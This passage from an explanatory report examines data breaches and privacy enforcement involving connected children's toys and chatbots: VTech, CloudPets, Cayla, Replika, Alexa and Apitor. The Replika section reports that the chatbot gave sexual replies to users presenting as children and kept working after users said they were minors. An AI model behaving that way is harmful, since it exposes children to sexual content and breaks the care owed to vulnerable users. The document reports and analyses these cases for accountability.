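The most personal material came from Kid Connect. Motherboard's *Hacker Obtained Children's Headshots and Chatlogs From Toymaker VTech* reports that the intruder downloaded more than 190 gigabytes of photos. Many were blank or duplicates, so nobody established how many children they showed. He also obtained voice recordings and about a year of chats between parents and children. One message read, "You are my HERO!Daddy!100 percent!" Rhysider, host of the security podcast Darknet Diaries, played a recording from the breach in which a child recites the American Pledge of Allegiance.

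VTech said it needed to store only undelivered messages, and only for 30 days, according to Boing Boing's *Vtech toy data-breach gets worse* (2015). But the logs the intruder shared went back further, to December 2014, and included a child's message from Christmas Day.

### The FTC's case against VTech

In January 2018, the FTC announced charges against VTech and a settlement in its first children's privacy case about connected toys. The FTC (2018) alleged that VTech had not told parents directly what Kid Connect collected and had not obtained their verifiable consent. VTech also had no adequate way to check that the person registering was a parent and not a child, according to the FTC's *VTech settlement cautions companies keep COPPA-covered data secure* (2018).

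The remaining charges concerned security. VTech's privacy policy promised to encrypt the details parents submitted "in most cases", scrambling them so that only someone with a digital key could read them. The FTC alleged that the company had encrypted none of them. It also alleged that VTech had no system to detect intruders or notice large amounts of data leaving its network, had not tested its sites against well-known attacks such as SQL injection, and had not properly separated its test environment from the live one.

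VTech agreed to pay $650,000 and to run a security programme, with independent audits every two years for 20 years. Under the order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018), the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The payment was about one dollar for each of the 638,000 children's Kid Connect accounts that the FTC counted.

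VTech described its breaches of COPPA as "technical" and said that parents who bought its products knew how Kid Connect worked. This is partly true, because parents set up the accounts and approved their children's contacts. But they might still not have expected the company to store a year of family messages. VTech had also tried to pass the risk to its customers. Rhysider reports that in early 2016 it changed its terms so that users acknowledged their information "may be intercepted or later acquired by unauthorized parties".

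### The open database at CloudPets

CloudPets toys let relatives send a child a voice message from a phone app. The child could squeeze the toy's arm to record a reply, as Global News' *Internet-connected toys are cool, but not worth the risk* explains. Spiral Toys, the small Californian company that owned the brand, kept the recordings and profile photos on Amazon's file storage service. A separate account database held children's names and birthdays (without the year), the relatives allowed to contact them, and the web address of every recording.

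The CloudPets database had no password, so anyone on the internet could connect to it. Hunt's *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* gives the fullest account. The database contained 821,296 user records and 2,182,337 entries for voice messages. Spiral Toys had labelled the two copies of the database "test" and "staging", names that programmers use for systems under development, but both contained real customers' data. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had listed them by 25 December 2016. A man attending one of Hunt's workshops found his own record in the leaked data. He had opened his account that Christmas Day, when his daughter received the toy.

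At least two people tried to warn the company. One wrote on 30 December. The other tried two addresses the next day and contacted the firm that hosted the database on 4 January. Neither got an answer. On 7 January, somebody deleted both copies and left an empty-looking database called PLEASE_READ. Two more with similar names appeared the following day. Hunt did not see their contents, but attackers were leaving databases with the same names on many other unprotected systems and demanding one bitcoin in return for the data. Motherboard reported that attackers had overwritten CloudPets' data twice.

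Spiral Toys later said the wave of attacks had hit more than 28,000 databases around the world, so the extortionists were probably looking for any open database and may never have listened to a child's message. But other people had also accessed the database. The person who sent Hunt 583,000 of the user records associated with people who trade stolen data, and Hunt could not tell how far the records had spread.

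Parents heard nothing until Hunt and Motherboard published the story in late February. Spiral Toys' chief executive, Mark Meyers, said it was "completely false" that two million messages had leaked, according to The Washington Times (2017). He also defended not replying to Motherboard's reporter, saying "you don't respond to some random person about a data breach". The company told California's attorney general that it had first heard of a possible breach on 22 February. In the same notice, it said it had confirmed that the problem was fixed on 9 January. Hunt published a warning dated 31 December from the company's support system.

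Meyers had a point about the recordings, but it does not excuse the company. The open database contained the addresses of the audio files, not the audio, and Hunt does not know how many files strangers downloaded. CNNMoney (2017) included 2.2 million recordings in the exposed data, which is correct only in the sense that strangers could have downloaded them.

Researchers at the firm Context Security found that the toy itself was also insecure, because it used none of Bluetooth's built-in protections. They had been trying to reach Spiral Toys since October 2016. Shops kept selling CloudPets for more than a year after the breach became public. Walmart, Target and Amazon withdrew them by June 2018, after the Mozilla Foundation, which promotes internet privacy, publicised new tests showing that the toys were still insecure.

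Spiral Toys' finances may explain some of its behaviour. Its market value was about $262,000 when Hunt wrote, and he suspected that it had more or less stopped operating. Parents who trust a toymaker with recordings also depend on it staying in business to keep those recordings safe.

### How each protection failed

A company normally protects a database with a password and lets only its own computers connect to it. CloudPets' database had neither protection, so anyone on the internet could easily read it. Strangers could find it without already knowing it existed, because people constantly run programs that search the internet for open databases.

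The audio files had a different weakness. Amazon's service would send a recording to anyone who had its web address. The addresses were long strings of apparently random characters that nobody could realistically guess, but the open database listed more than two million of them.

Weak passwords were a third way in. A careful company stores each password only as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can directly turn back into the password, and compares hashes when somebody logs in. A thief who has the hashes can scramble guesses in the same way and look for matches. Spiral Toys used a good hashing method called bcrypt, which is deliberately slow and so slows down each guess. But the company let parents choose a password as short as "a", and its own tutorial used "qwe" as an example. Hunt tried a handful of obvious passwords and quickly found many matches. Anyone who did the same could have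 logged in to the app as the parent and played the messages.

VTech made the opposite mistake with parents' passwords. It hashed them with MD5, a fast and outdated method, without adding the random text, known as a salt, that stops thieves from looking up common passwords in ready-made lists. Hunt pasted the first hash in the file into Google and learned that the password was "welcome81". So even a parent who had chosen a fairly sensible password had little protection. VTech had encrypted the photos and recordings but left the keys on the servers that the intruder had broken into.

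### What a voice or photograph allows

Some of this harm did not depend on how intimate the data was. Even if Spiral Toys had stored only email addresses and passwords, an open database would have exposed parents to spam, fraudulent emails and break-ins at other sites where they used the same password. Parents can repair most of that damage by changing their passwords or, at worst, their email address.

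Even if nobody had broken into VTech, the company would still have held a year of messages that families probably thought were gone once read. Hunt doubted that typical CloudPets parents realised that every recording became a file on the internet. Parents and children were confiding in each other rather than in a machine, but they were still oversharing if they would have objected to the company keeping a copy. The FTC's charges about notice and consent address this harm, while its charges about encryption and intruders address the harm from poor security.

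The two harms are worst in combination.

| What leaks | What a stranger can do with it | Can the family replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Send spam or fraudulent messages to the parent | Yes |
| Password | Open any account that uses it | Yes |
| Birth date or answer to a security question | Help to impersonate someone | The date no, the answer only by inventing a false one |
| Photograph | Recognise the child | No, though children's faces change |
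| Voice message | Hear private family talk, and possibly imitate the speaker | No, though children's voices change |

VTech had linked the children's records to their parents', so the intruder could have found a child's photo together with the child's home address, as the FTC pointed out. The Canadian commissioner warned that such profiles could put children at risk of "being maliciously targeted". A stranger who knows a five-year-old's face, street and nickname could plausibly pretend to be a friend of the family. With only an email address, the stranger could contact a parent, who is much more likely to be suspicious. VTech did not need a street address to deliver messages between a tablet and a phone, and the photos would have been less dangerous without one.

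Recordings may also have become more useful to criminals since 2017, because voices are now so easy to copy. A scammer could use a parent's voice to ask a grandparent for money. The children's voices have probably changed since the CloudPets recordings, but the parents and grandparents who left messages for them will sound much the same. CloudPets accounts held fewer than three messages on average. A toy that talks with a child all afternoon collects far more data that could leak, as happened with Bondu and Miko in 2026.

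There is no evidence that anyone used the VTech or CloudPets recordings in these ways. British police formally cautioned a 22-year-old man for the VTech intrusion, and the Canadian commissioner reported that the data had been recovered from his devices. Rhysider had not seen the data for sale. But Hunt told Fortune (2015) that he "wouldn't trust" the intruder's promise to do nothing with it, and the intruder thought others could have got in before him. A family that received a scam call years later would have little chance of tracing it to a toy.

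A US judge dismissed a lawsuit by a group of parents against VTech in July 2017 because they could not show that the breach had harmed them. According to Rhysider, the judge looked for identity theft or other damage and noted that the intruder had not meant to misuse the data. That test is reasonable for a stolen password, which does little harm until somebody uses it, but works less well for a child's message to her parents. One girl used a CloudPets toy to tell her parents, "Hello mommy and daddy, I love you so much". Most parents would mind a stranger hearing that, even if the stranger did nothing else with it.

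## My Friend Cayla and Replika: enforcement in Europe

People got into VTech's and CloudPets' data over the internet, whereas My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that won toy awards in 2014, let anyone nearby with an ordinary phone listen through it. Germany and France acted against the doll in 2017 under older national laws. The EU's GDPR took effect in 2018, and Italy's regulator later used it to fine the company behind Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

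### How a stranger could listen through Cayla

The Cayla doll contained little more than a microphone and a speaker. It connected by Bluetooth to a phone or tablet app, which sent the child's speech away for recognition and looked up answers on Wikipedia. Cayla's maker, Genesis, also sold a robot called i-Que that worked the same way. In 2016 the publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council examined both toys along with Hello Barbie and hired the consultancy Bouvet to test them.

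Before a Bluetooth device accepts a new phone, the owner usually has to type a code or press a button on the device. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) reports that Cayla and i-Que required neither. The doll appeared in a phone's list of nearby devices as "Top Toy Cayla", and tapping that name connected it. The phone treated the doll as a hands-free headset, so an eavesdropper didn't need the app. The eavesdropper could call the connected phone from a second one, then hear the room through the doll and talk to the child. The only sign was a light in the doll's necklace, which turned on when the microphone was active.

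The doll still accepted connections from new phones after it had been on for half an hour. It refused them only while it was connected to another device, so it was most exposed when a child had finished playing and left it switched on.

Bouvet's testers also measured how close an eavesdropper would have to be.

| Between the phone and the doll | Phone new to the doll | Phone that had connected before |
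|---|---|---|
| Open space | 13 metres | 20 metres |
| Double-glazed window | About 1 metre | 5 metres |
| Concrete wall | No connection | Connected without difficulty |

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) gives the range for connecting to Cayla as 15 metres, or somewhat less through concrete, but Bouvet measured a shorter range for a stranger's phone. A passer-by would have had to stand almost against the window to connect, although the sound then remained intelligible from 10 metres away. A neighbour or relative who had connected before could connect more easily. Bouvet tested only ordinary phones, not the more powerful transmitters that a determined eavesdropper could buy.

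A button on the doll, or a random code for each new phone, would have fixed the problem. Hello Barbie had other faults, but the child had to hold down a button to use its microphone. Bouvet thought the choice to leave out such protections probably traded security for lower cost and greater convenience.

Genesis had known about the flaw for almost two years. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, demonstrated it in early 2015. The doll's UK distributor told the BBC that this was "an isolated example carried out by a specialist team". Genesis told the Wall Street Journal that the vulnerabilities had been fixed, but Bouvet's tests in late 2016 showed that they had not. Genesis had also released a new version, Party Time Cayla, with the same unprotected connection.

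The council was also concerned about who received children's words in ordinary use. Bouvet saw the app upload encrypted data, probably sound recordings, to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where the speech-recognition company Nuance has its main offices. Genesis did not seem to receive anything. Nuance's privacy policy allowed it to use the data it received for advertising and marketing, and gave no retention period. Cayla's terms ran to 6,250 words and let the app's supplier collect names from the phone's address book to improve speech recognition, although Bouvet did not see the address book leave the phone. Parents who wanted to know about changes to the terms had to keep checking a website.

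In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council sent its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016) to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman. The council also pointed out a gap in European product law. The Toy Safety Directive covered dangers such as sharp parts, fire, chemicals and radioactivity, but not digital security, so a doll could pass every toy safety test and still let a stranger speak to a young child.

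### Germany's ban and France's formal notice

Germany acted first, using telecommunications law rather than data protection law. On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, announced that it had banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. It relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which prohibits certain disguised transmitters. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the section covers an object that looks like another object or an everyday item and is for that reason, or because of how it works, particularly suitable for secretly listening to private speech or taking pictures.

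This approach was practical because the agency did not have to show that anybody had listened to a child, or work out whether Genesis, Nuance or the app's supplier was responsible for the recordings. A better privacy policy or a parent's consent would not have made the doll legal, because the law concerns what the object can do. But the ban does not limit how long a company may keep a conversation, so it is of little use against a toy that records openly and stores everything.

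Section 90 bans possession as well as manufacture, distribution and import, according to *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, by the international law firm CMS. Parents who had bought the doll in good faith therefore owned something illegal. Conradis (2017) reported for Deutsche Welle that the agency had warned parents about the doll, in an article titled *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*. The agency's own announcement was milder than that headline. The agency said it assumed that parents would make sure the doll posed no risk. It also said that it had not asked shops for buyers' details and did not plan to take action against parents. It left any criminal liability to prosecutors.

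The agency later applied the same section to children's smart watches that could be used for listening. In 2021 it got more than 4,600 prohibited products of all kinds taken off internet platforms, up from 2,170 the year before, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2021).

France used data protection law. A consumer association had alerted the French data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), to the toys' poor security. Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys* reports that the CNIL carried out online inspections in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to Genesis in Hong Kong. The CNIL issued a formal notice on 20 November and published it on 4 December.

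In its notice, the CNIL found two breaches of the French Data Protection Act of 1978. The first was a failure to respect privacy, because anyone with a Bluetooth device could connect to the toys unnoticed and hear a family's conversations. CMS's *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018) places this breach under Article 1 of the Act and reports that a phone could connect from nine metres away, even from outside the building. That is much further than Bouvet managed through a window, perhaps because the buildings or phones differed. The second breach was that Genesis had not told families what it did with their data, including that it sent the data outside the EU.

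The formal notice was not itself a penalty, and Genesis would not face one if it complied within two months. The CNIL's *Bilan d’activité 2018* dates the end of the procedure to 20 July 2018. *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Genesis had dealt with "several of the issues" and that the CNIL concluded after further checks that the toys no longer processed data in a way that the French Act covered. That would settle the complaint about informing users. It is less clear that it settled the complaint about eavesdropping, because a stranger could use the doll as a headset without Genesis processing any data.

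### What the GDPR requires when a child talks

The GDPR had taken effect two months earlier. CMS points out that it raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's turnover, whichever is greater. The regulation has no chapter on toys, and its provisions on children's data, known as GDPR-K, are scattered among its general rules.

Article 6 lists the six legal bases for using personal data, including consent, a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interests" where these outweigh the effect on the person. Answering a child's question and using it to train a speech recogniser are separate purposes, so the company needs a legal basis for each.

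Article 8 lets each country choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent for themselves online. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and the United Kingdom 13. Below that age, the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. A toymaker therefore needs a parent's consent for a 14-year-old in Germany but not for one in Italy. These differences don't affect most users of talking toys, who are small children below the age limit in every country.

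A company must also explain itself in language that its audience understands. The GDPR's preamble says that information addressed to a child should be in language "that the child can easily understand". This rule is sensible for a 12-year-old using a chatbot, but a four-year-old cannot read even a plain notice. Nor did the children in Zwart's experiment who best remembered a robot's spoken explanations disclose less than the others. For young children, rules on what a company may collect probably matter more than rules on what it must explain.

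The main such rule is data minimisation. Under Article 5, a company may process only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A related rule limits how long it may keep data that identify someone. A toymaker that stores transcripts for 90 days, as Curio does, would have to show why it needs them for that long. Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into a product from the start and to make the protective settings the default.

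Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, religion and a few other subjects. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception is explicit consent. That consent is hard to get in conversation. A company that asks for a diagnosis on a web form can ask for consent beside the question, but a child talking to a toy may mention an illness in the middle of a story. Even if a parent agreed to everything when setting up the toy, it is doubtful whether that agreement is specific enough, because nobody knew then what the child would say.

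### The UK Children's Code

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and added a code of practice on children, the Age Appropriate Design Code. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote the code's 15 standards, and companies have had to take account of them since September 2021. The code protects everyone under 18 and covers online services that children are likely to use, even those intended for adults.

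Under one standard, manufacturers of connected toys and devices should make clear who handles the data, both at the point of sale and during set-up. They should avoid collecting data passively, for instance through a microphone that listens when nobody is using the toy. They should also expect people of different ages to use the same device. ToyTalk's registration system for Hello Barbie did not account for this when a friend's daughter picked up the doll at a birthday party.

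Two of the general standards apply directly to confiding. Services should not use design tricks that lead children to give unnecessary personal data. That rule could plausibly cover a toy that asks about family quarrels to keep a conversation going. If a parent can monitor the child, the service should also give the child an obvious sign of it, so an app that secretly shows a parent every word would not meet the standard.

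The regulator and the courts must take the code into account, and a company that ignores it may find it harder to show that it has complied with data protection law, though breaking the code is not a separate offence. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over whether it had properly assessed the risks that its chatbot My AI posed to teenagers. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a fine.

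### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further in its action against Replika, a chatbot run by the San Francisco company Luka. Luka has promoted Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and look for love. Users would be unlikely to get these benefits without talking about themselves. In early 2023, journalists reported that Replika gave sexual replies to people who presented themselves as children.

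The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and it kept working even when users said they were minors. The Garante also found that the privacy policy did not explain Luka's legal basis for processing data. It reasoned that a contract could not be the basis for processing children's data, because Italian law does not allow minors to enter into a contract that makes so much of their personal data available. It added that features meant to influence a person's mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people.

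Luka blocked Replika in Italy and defended itself in a series of letters. It said that the service was for adults only, that it collected little data at registration, and that it shared conversations only with essential service providers and did not use them for advertising. It cited its contract with users as the legal basis for running the chatbot, and legitimate interest as the basis for improving the language model. It said the improvement work used short extracts from conversations, which were shuffled and stripped of names and other identifying details.

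Luka also argued, in response to Article 9, that users who told the chatbot something sensitive did so spontaneously and thereby gave explicit consent. This is hard to accept, because someone who chooses to tell Replika about their depression may not know that a company will keep the message or take extracts from it. Treating disclosure as consent to processing would also weaken Article 9's protection in the conversations where people reveal the most.

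In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met certain conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered, ask for their age, and prevent children it had turned away from immediately trying again with another birth date. It also had to make it easy for people to see, correct and delete their data, and to plan better ways to keep out minors and let users report unsuitable replies. Luka reported in July that it had complied.

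The investigation continued, and in February 2024 the Garante formally accused Luka of several breaches. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out its decision, which assessed the service mainly as it stood on 2 February 2023.

The Garante first had to establish that it had jurisdiction. Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead regulator. But it never named the Dutch company or gave its address, and its terms described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante concluded that Luka had not shown any base in the EU, so each national authority could act for its own territory. Foreign toymakers without a European office could likewise, in principle, face a separate case in every country where they sell.

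The Garante found that Luka had listed its legal grounds in such general terms that nobody could tell which one covered which use of the data. The privacy policy gave no legal basis for developing the language model. The Garante did not decide whether a contract or legitimate interest could have been valid, and kept that question for a separate investigation. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, summarises the finding more broadly, as a failure to demonstrate a valid legal basis.

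The findings on transparency were more concrete. The policy was available only in English and gave no storage period. It instructed children under 13 not to use the service but did not make clear that everyone under 18 was barred. Luka had told the Garante in a letter that it kept data for as long as it thought reasonably necessary to give users "a safe, enjoyable and successful experience", a description that would fit almost any period.

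The Garante treated the lack of age checks as a failure of data minimisation as well as child protection. Luka said that Replika was only for adults, so the Garante reasoned that the company had no need for children's data and had collected more than its purpose required by letting children in without any check. It found breaches of Article 5 and of the duties to plan for and build in data protection.

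The Garante applied the same reasoning to the child-consent rules in Article 8. It found no breach because Replika was not offered to minors and Luka did not need a legal basis for processing that was not supposed to happen. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Garante's 2023 order, which noted that Luka's terms let people under 18 use the app with a parent or guardian's authorisation. The finding also means that a company can avoid Article 8 by declaring its chatbot adults-only, although it must then make some effort to keep children out.

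Luka's newer age checks were still easy to get round in 2025. A child could register with a false birth date and later enter the true one in the profile without losing access. The 24-hour wait after a failed attempt did not work in a browser's private mode. Software meant to spot minors from what they wrote reacted only when someone plainly stated that they were under 18. Fixing this last fault would reduce privacy, because a system that looks for subtler signs of age has to analyse everybody's conversations more closely.

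The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka on 19 May 2025 in a press release, *AI* (2025). It also ordered Luka to correct the remaining faults and began the separate investigation, which covers how Luka trains the model and whether it anonymises the data. A note on the announcement mentions a pending appeal, and it is unclear whether a court had ruled on it by December 2026.

The Garante cited Article 9 in its emergency order but left it out of the formal accusations in 2024. The 2025 decision therefore did not rule on Luka's claim that people consent to the processing of a secret by sharing it. For anyone interested in what people confide, this was the most disappointing part of the outcome.

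### Few GDPR fines for toymakers

European regulators have fined very few makers of talking toys under the GDPR, if any. The largest penalties over children's data have gone to social networks. Ireland's regulator fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in both cases partly because default settings made children's accounts or contact details public. In the United States, the FTC has brought cases against toymakers including VTech and Apitor.

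The lack of fines is poor evidence that the toys comply, because there are other possible explanations. Toymakers are often small companies based outside Europe, and a regulator with limited staff can protect far more children by investigating TikTok. A parent may also never find out what data a toy sends, and so never complain.

### Product rules for connected toys

BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, responded to the German ban by calling for product laws that dealt with hacking and spying. Its *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* warned that many similar products were on sale and that more would follow. The EU has since adopted three sets of rules that address the weakness, on the following dates.

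| EU rule | What it requires for a talking toy | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Equipment Directive, added security requirements | Safeguards for personal data and privacy | 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Prompt reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting and of severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Secure design and security updates | 11 December 2027 |
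| Toy Safety Regulation | A safety assessment that also considers children's mental health | 1 August 2030 |

The Radio Equipment Directive dates from 2014, but its privacy safeguards did not apply until the European Commission activated them for particular products. They now cover toys that contain a radio and can process personal data. Bluetooth is a radio, so a new doll that let any phone connect without a check would almost certainly fail to meet them. A national authority can have such a product withdrawn from sale in its country without having to argue, as Germany did, that a doll is a disguised listening device.

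The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers both a connected toy and the remote services it needs to work, so it could have applied to CloudPets' open database as well as its insecure Bluetooth. Manufacturers must give people an address for reporting flaws and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. Under these rules, Genesis could not simply have told a newspaper that it had fixed Cayla, and Spiral Toys could not lawfully have ignored the people who wrote to it. The Act also requires stricter checks before sale for internet-connected toys that talk, film or track a child's location. Their makers must either follow recognised European standards in full or have an outside body assess the product.

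These rules mostly protect a conversation from outsiders. A toy with a secure connection and server can comply with them even if its maker keeps years of transcripts. Only the GDPR's rules on purpose, minimisation and storage would restrict that.

The Toy Safety Regulation replaces the directive that the Norwegian council criticised. It entered into force at the start of 2026, but manufacturers have until August 2030 to comply. They must then consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, which might cover a toy that discourages a child from saying goodbye. The regulation largely leaves security to the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither the new design requirements nor the radio rules cover toys that families bought before the rules applied, so a Cayla bought in 2016 would presumably still accept a connection from any nearby phone.

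## Amazon Alexa and Apitor: enforcement of the US children's privacy law

In the United States, most cases about what machines collect from children have relied on COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law. In May 2023, after the VTech settlement, the government accused Amazon of keeping what children said to Alexa, its voice assistant. In September 2025 it accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting another company collect children's locations.

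### What COPPA requires

Congress left the details to the FTC, whose current rules are in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company must follow them if its website or online service is directed to children, or if it actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child. An app or server that a toy depends on counts as an online service.

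The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by considering its subject matter, characters, music and advertising, along with evidence about who uses it. A talking bear sold for three-year-olds qualifies. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably does not, so its maker has duties under COPPA only towards users it knows are under 13, which gives the company some reason to avoid learning users' ages. A service that appeals to children but is mainly aimed at other people may ask all visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13.

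Personal information includes names, addresses, precise locations and any audio file containing a child's voice. A transcript of a child saying "I'm sad" doesn't identify anyone by itself, but like any information about a child, it becomes personal information once a company combines it with an identifier, such as a name or a device's serial number. If parents can read a toy's transcripts in an app, the company must have linked them to an account, so the transcripts would almost certainly count.

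Before collecting any data, the company must tell the parent directly what data it intends to collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it, and then get verifiable parental consent. A parent can consent by signing a form, making a card payment that notifies the account holder, speaking to trained staff by phone or video, or showing government identification. Consent by email or text message, with a follow-up step to confirm it, is enough only if the company does not disclose the data to third parties. ToyTalk presumably used this method when it emailed Hello Barbie's owners the "I give permission" button.

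Parents can later ask to see what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection, although the company may then end the service. The company may not require a child to disclose more than is reasonably needed to take part in a game or other activity. It must run a written security programme and get written assurances from outside companies that handle the data. It may keep the data only as long as the purpose for collecting it reasonably requires.

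### When a recording needs no consent

The FTC added recordings of children's voices to the definition of personal information in 2013. Read literally, the change meant that a company needed a parent's consent before a child could ask its smart speaker for the weather. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), receiving a recording still counted as collecting it, however briefly the company kept it. But the FTC would not act over missing consent if the company used the voice only in place of typing and then deleted the recording immediately. The FTC reasoned that some children cannot write yet, and that a recording deleted so quickly is unlikely to help anyone contact a child.

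The FTC wrote a similar exception into the rules in 2025. According to *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a company using the exception must collect no other personal information, use the recording only to answer the child's specific request, and delete it immediately afterwards. The company must also describe the practice in its online privacy notice.

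A child asking the time fits this exception, but most conversations with a talking toy do not. A child who says "I'm sad" is hardly making a specific request, and the 2017 policy did not cover devices that ask a child for personal information such as a name. A toy that saves transcripts to a family's account is collecting other personal information, so its maker needs parental consent even if it deletes the audio at once. Curio says it asks parents for consent, and its promise not to keep audio would not exempt it from doing so.

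### What Amazon kept

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, describes how Alexa handled children's speech. In May 2018 Amazon launched a children's version of its Echo Dot smart speaker, along with services such as games and audiobooks. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their name, birth date and gender. When the speaker detected its wake word, usually "Alexa", it recorded the request. Amazon saved the request as audio and text and linked both to the child's profile. Another feature stored what children told Alexa to remember.

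By default, Amazon kept these recordings and transcripts indefinitely. It still had data from thousands of children who no longer used their profiles.

Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased only the audio and kept the transcript in other data stores, where it could use the text to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so the parent had every reason to think that both the recording and the transcript were gone. This was a serious failure for anything a child had confided, because a transcript contains the child's words and is easier to search than audio.

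Amazon also failed to delete some users' location data from the Alexa app because the data remained in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. It discovered the problem in February 2018, marked it as corrected that October, and found the following April that the problem persisted. Further errors kept emerging until early 2022, and Amazon never told the people affected. Deletion works only if the company has kept track of every copy, which users cannot check.

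According to the complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and about half of them had no business need to. Many did not work on Alexa products. The complaint does not give the number who listened to recordings.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to commands, let parents review old recordings, and improve speech recognition. The first reason is weak because, as the government pointed out, answering a request takes only a few seconds. The second is better because COPPA entitles parents to review what a company holds about their child. But this right does not oblige the company to keep anything, and few parents would want to hear their child's request for a joke from four years earlier.

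The third reason is the strongest, because children speak differently from adults, and better speech recognition might have stopped Gabbo from mishearing the three-year-old who said "I'm sad". The government replied only that improving Alexa did not require keeping recordings forever. That was enough to deal with Amazon, which had set no limit, but it gave other companies no guidance on a reasonable limit.

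### The $25 million settlement

The case followed a 2019 complaint to the FTC from groups including Fairplay, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023). Two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon let users have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months. It did not change the default, and Alexa was still keeping children's recordings indefinitely when the government sued almost four years later.

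Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. That is about $31 for each child's profile, far more than the dollar or so per child that VTech paid. But Amazon's annual revenue exceeded $380 billion, so it took in that much about every 35 minutes. The order probably mattered more to the company than the penalty. Security Magazine's *FTC charges Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings* reports that Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice and location data, and could not use such data to train its algorithms. Removing a recording's influence from software already trained on it is hard, so this ban probably did more to limit future use than to undo past use.

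The case also protected adults, whom COPPA does not cover. The government used the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, to challenge Amazon's promises that anyone could delete their recordings and location data. An adult who confides in a chatbot has similar protection if the company breaks a promise about deletion. If the company openly says it keeps everything, the FTC would have to show the practice is unfair, which is harder.

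### Apitor's robots and a hidden recipient

Apitor sells robot kits that teach children aged 6 to 14 to program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how the robots' Android app asked for access to the phone's location. The app displayed a message that it needed this permission to connect to the robot by Bluetooth, and users who refused could not connect.

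This explanation may well have been true. Nearby Bluetooth devices can reveal where a phone is, so older versions of Android required apps to get location permission before searching for them. Since 2021, Android has offered a separate Bluetooth permission for apps that do not need the user's location.

But Apitor's app also included JPush, ready-made software from the Chinese firm Jiguang that can send notifications to users' phones. Once a user had granted location permission, the app began sending the phone's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed the company to use location data for advertising and share it with others, though the complaint does not allege that Jiguang did either with these children's data.

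Apitor did not tell parents about this or ask for their consent. In its privacy policy, it said, "We care about children's privacy," and promised to comply with COPPA. The government used that promise as evidence that Apitor knew the rules, and estimated that the app had probably sent the locations of thousands of children.

Under the settlement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2025), Apitor neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had 60 days to delete the personal information of everyone who had used the Android app, unless it had properly notified a parent and obtained consent. This probably would not remove copies on JPush's servers, because Jiguang was not a party to the case. Apitor must also report changes in its business for ten years. According to the FTC, it must also ensure that any outside software it uses complies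 with COPPA.

The order includes a $500,000 penalty, but the government suspended all of it because Apitor could not afford to pay. The company will owe the full amount only if it lied about its finances. The FTC argued that the penalty and the order together would deter others. The order might deter them, but a small toymaker could reasonably conclude from the case that it would never have to pay a fine. However, bankrupting Apitor might have left nobody to carry out the deletions.

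### Silent collection and spoken words

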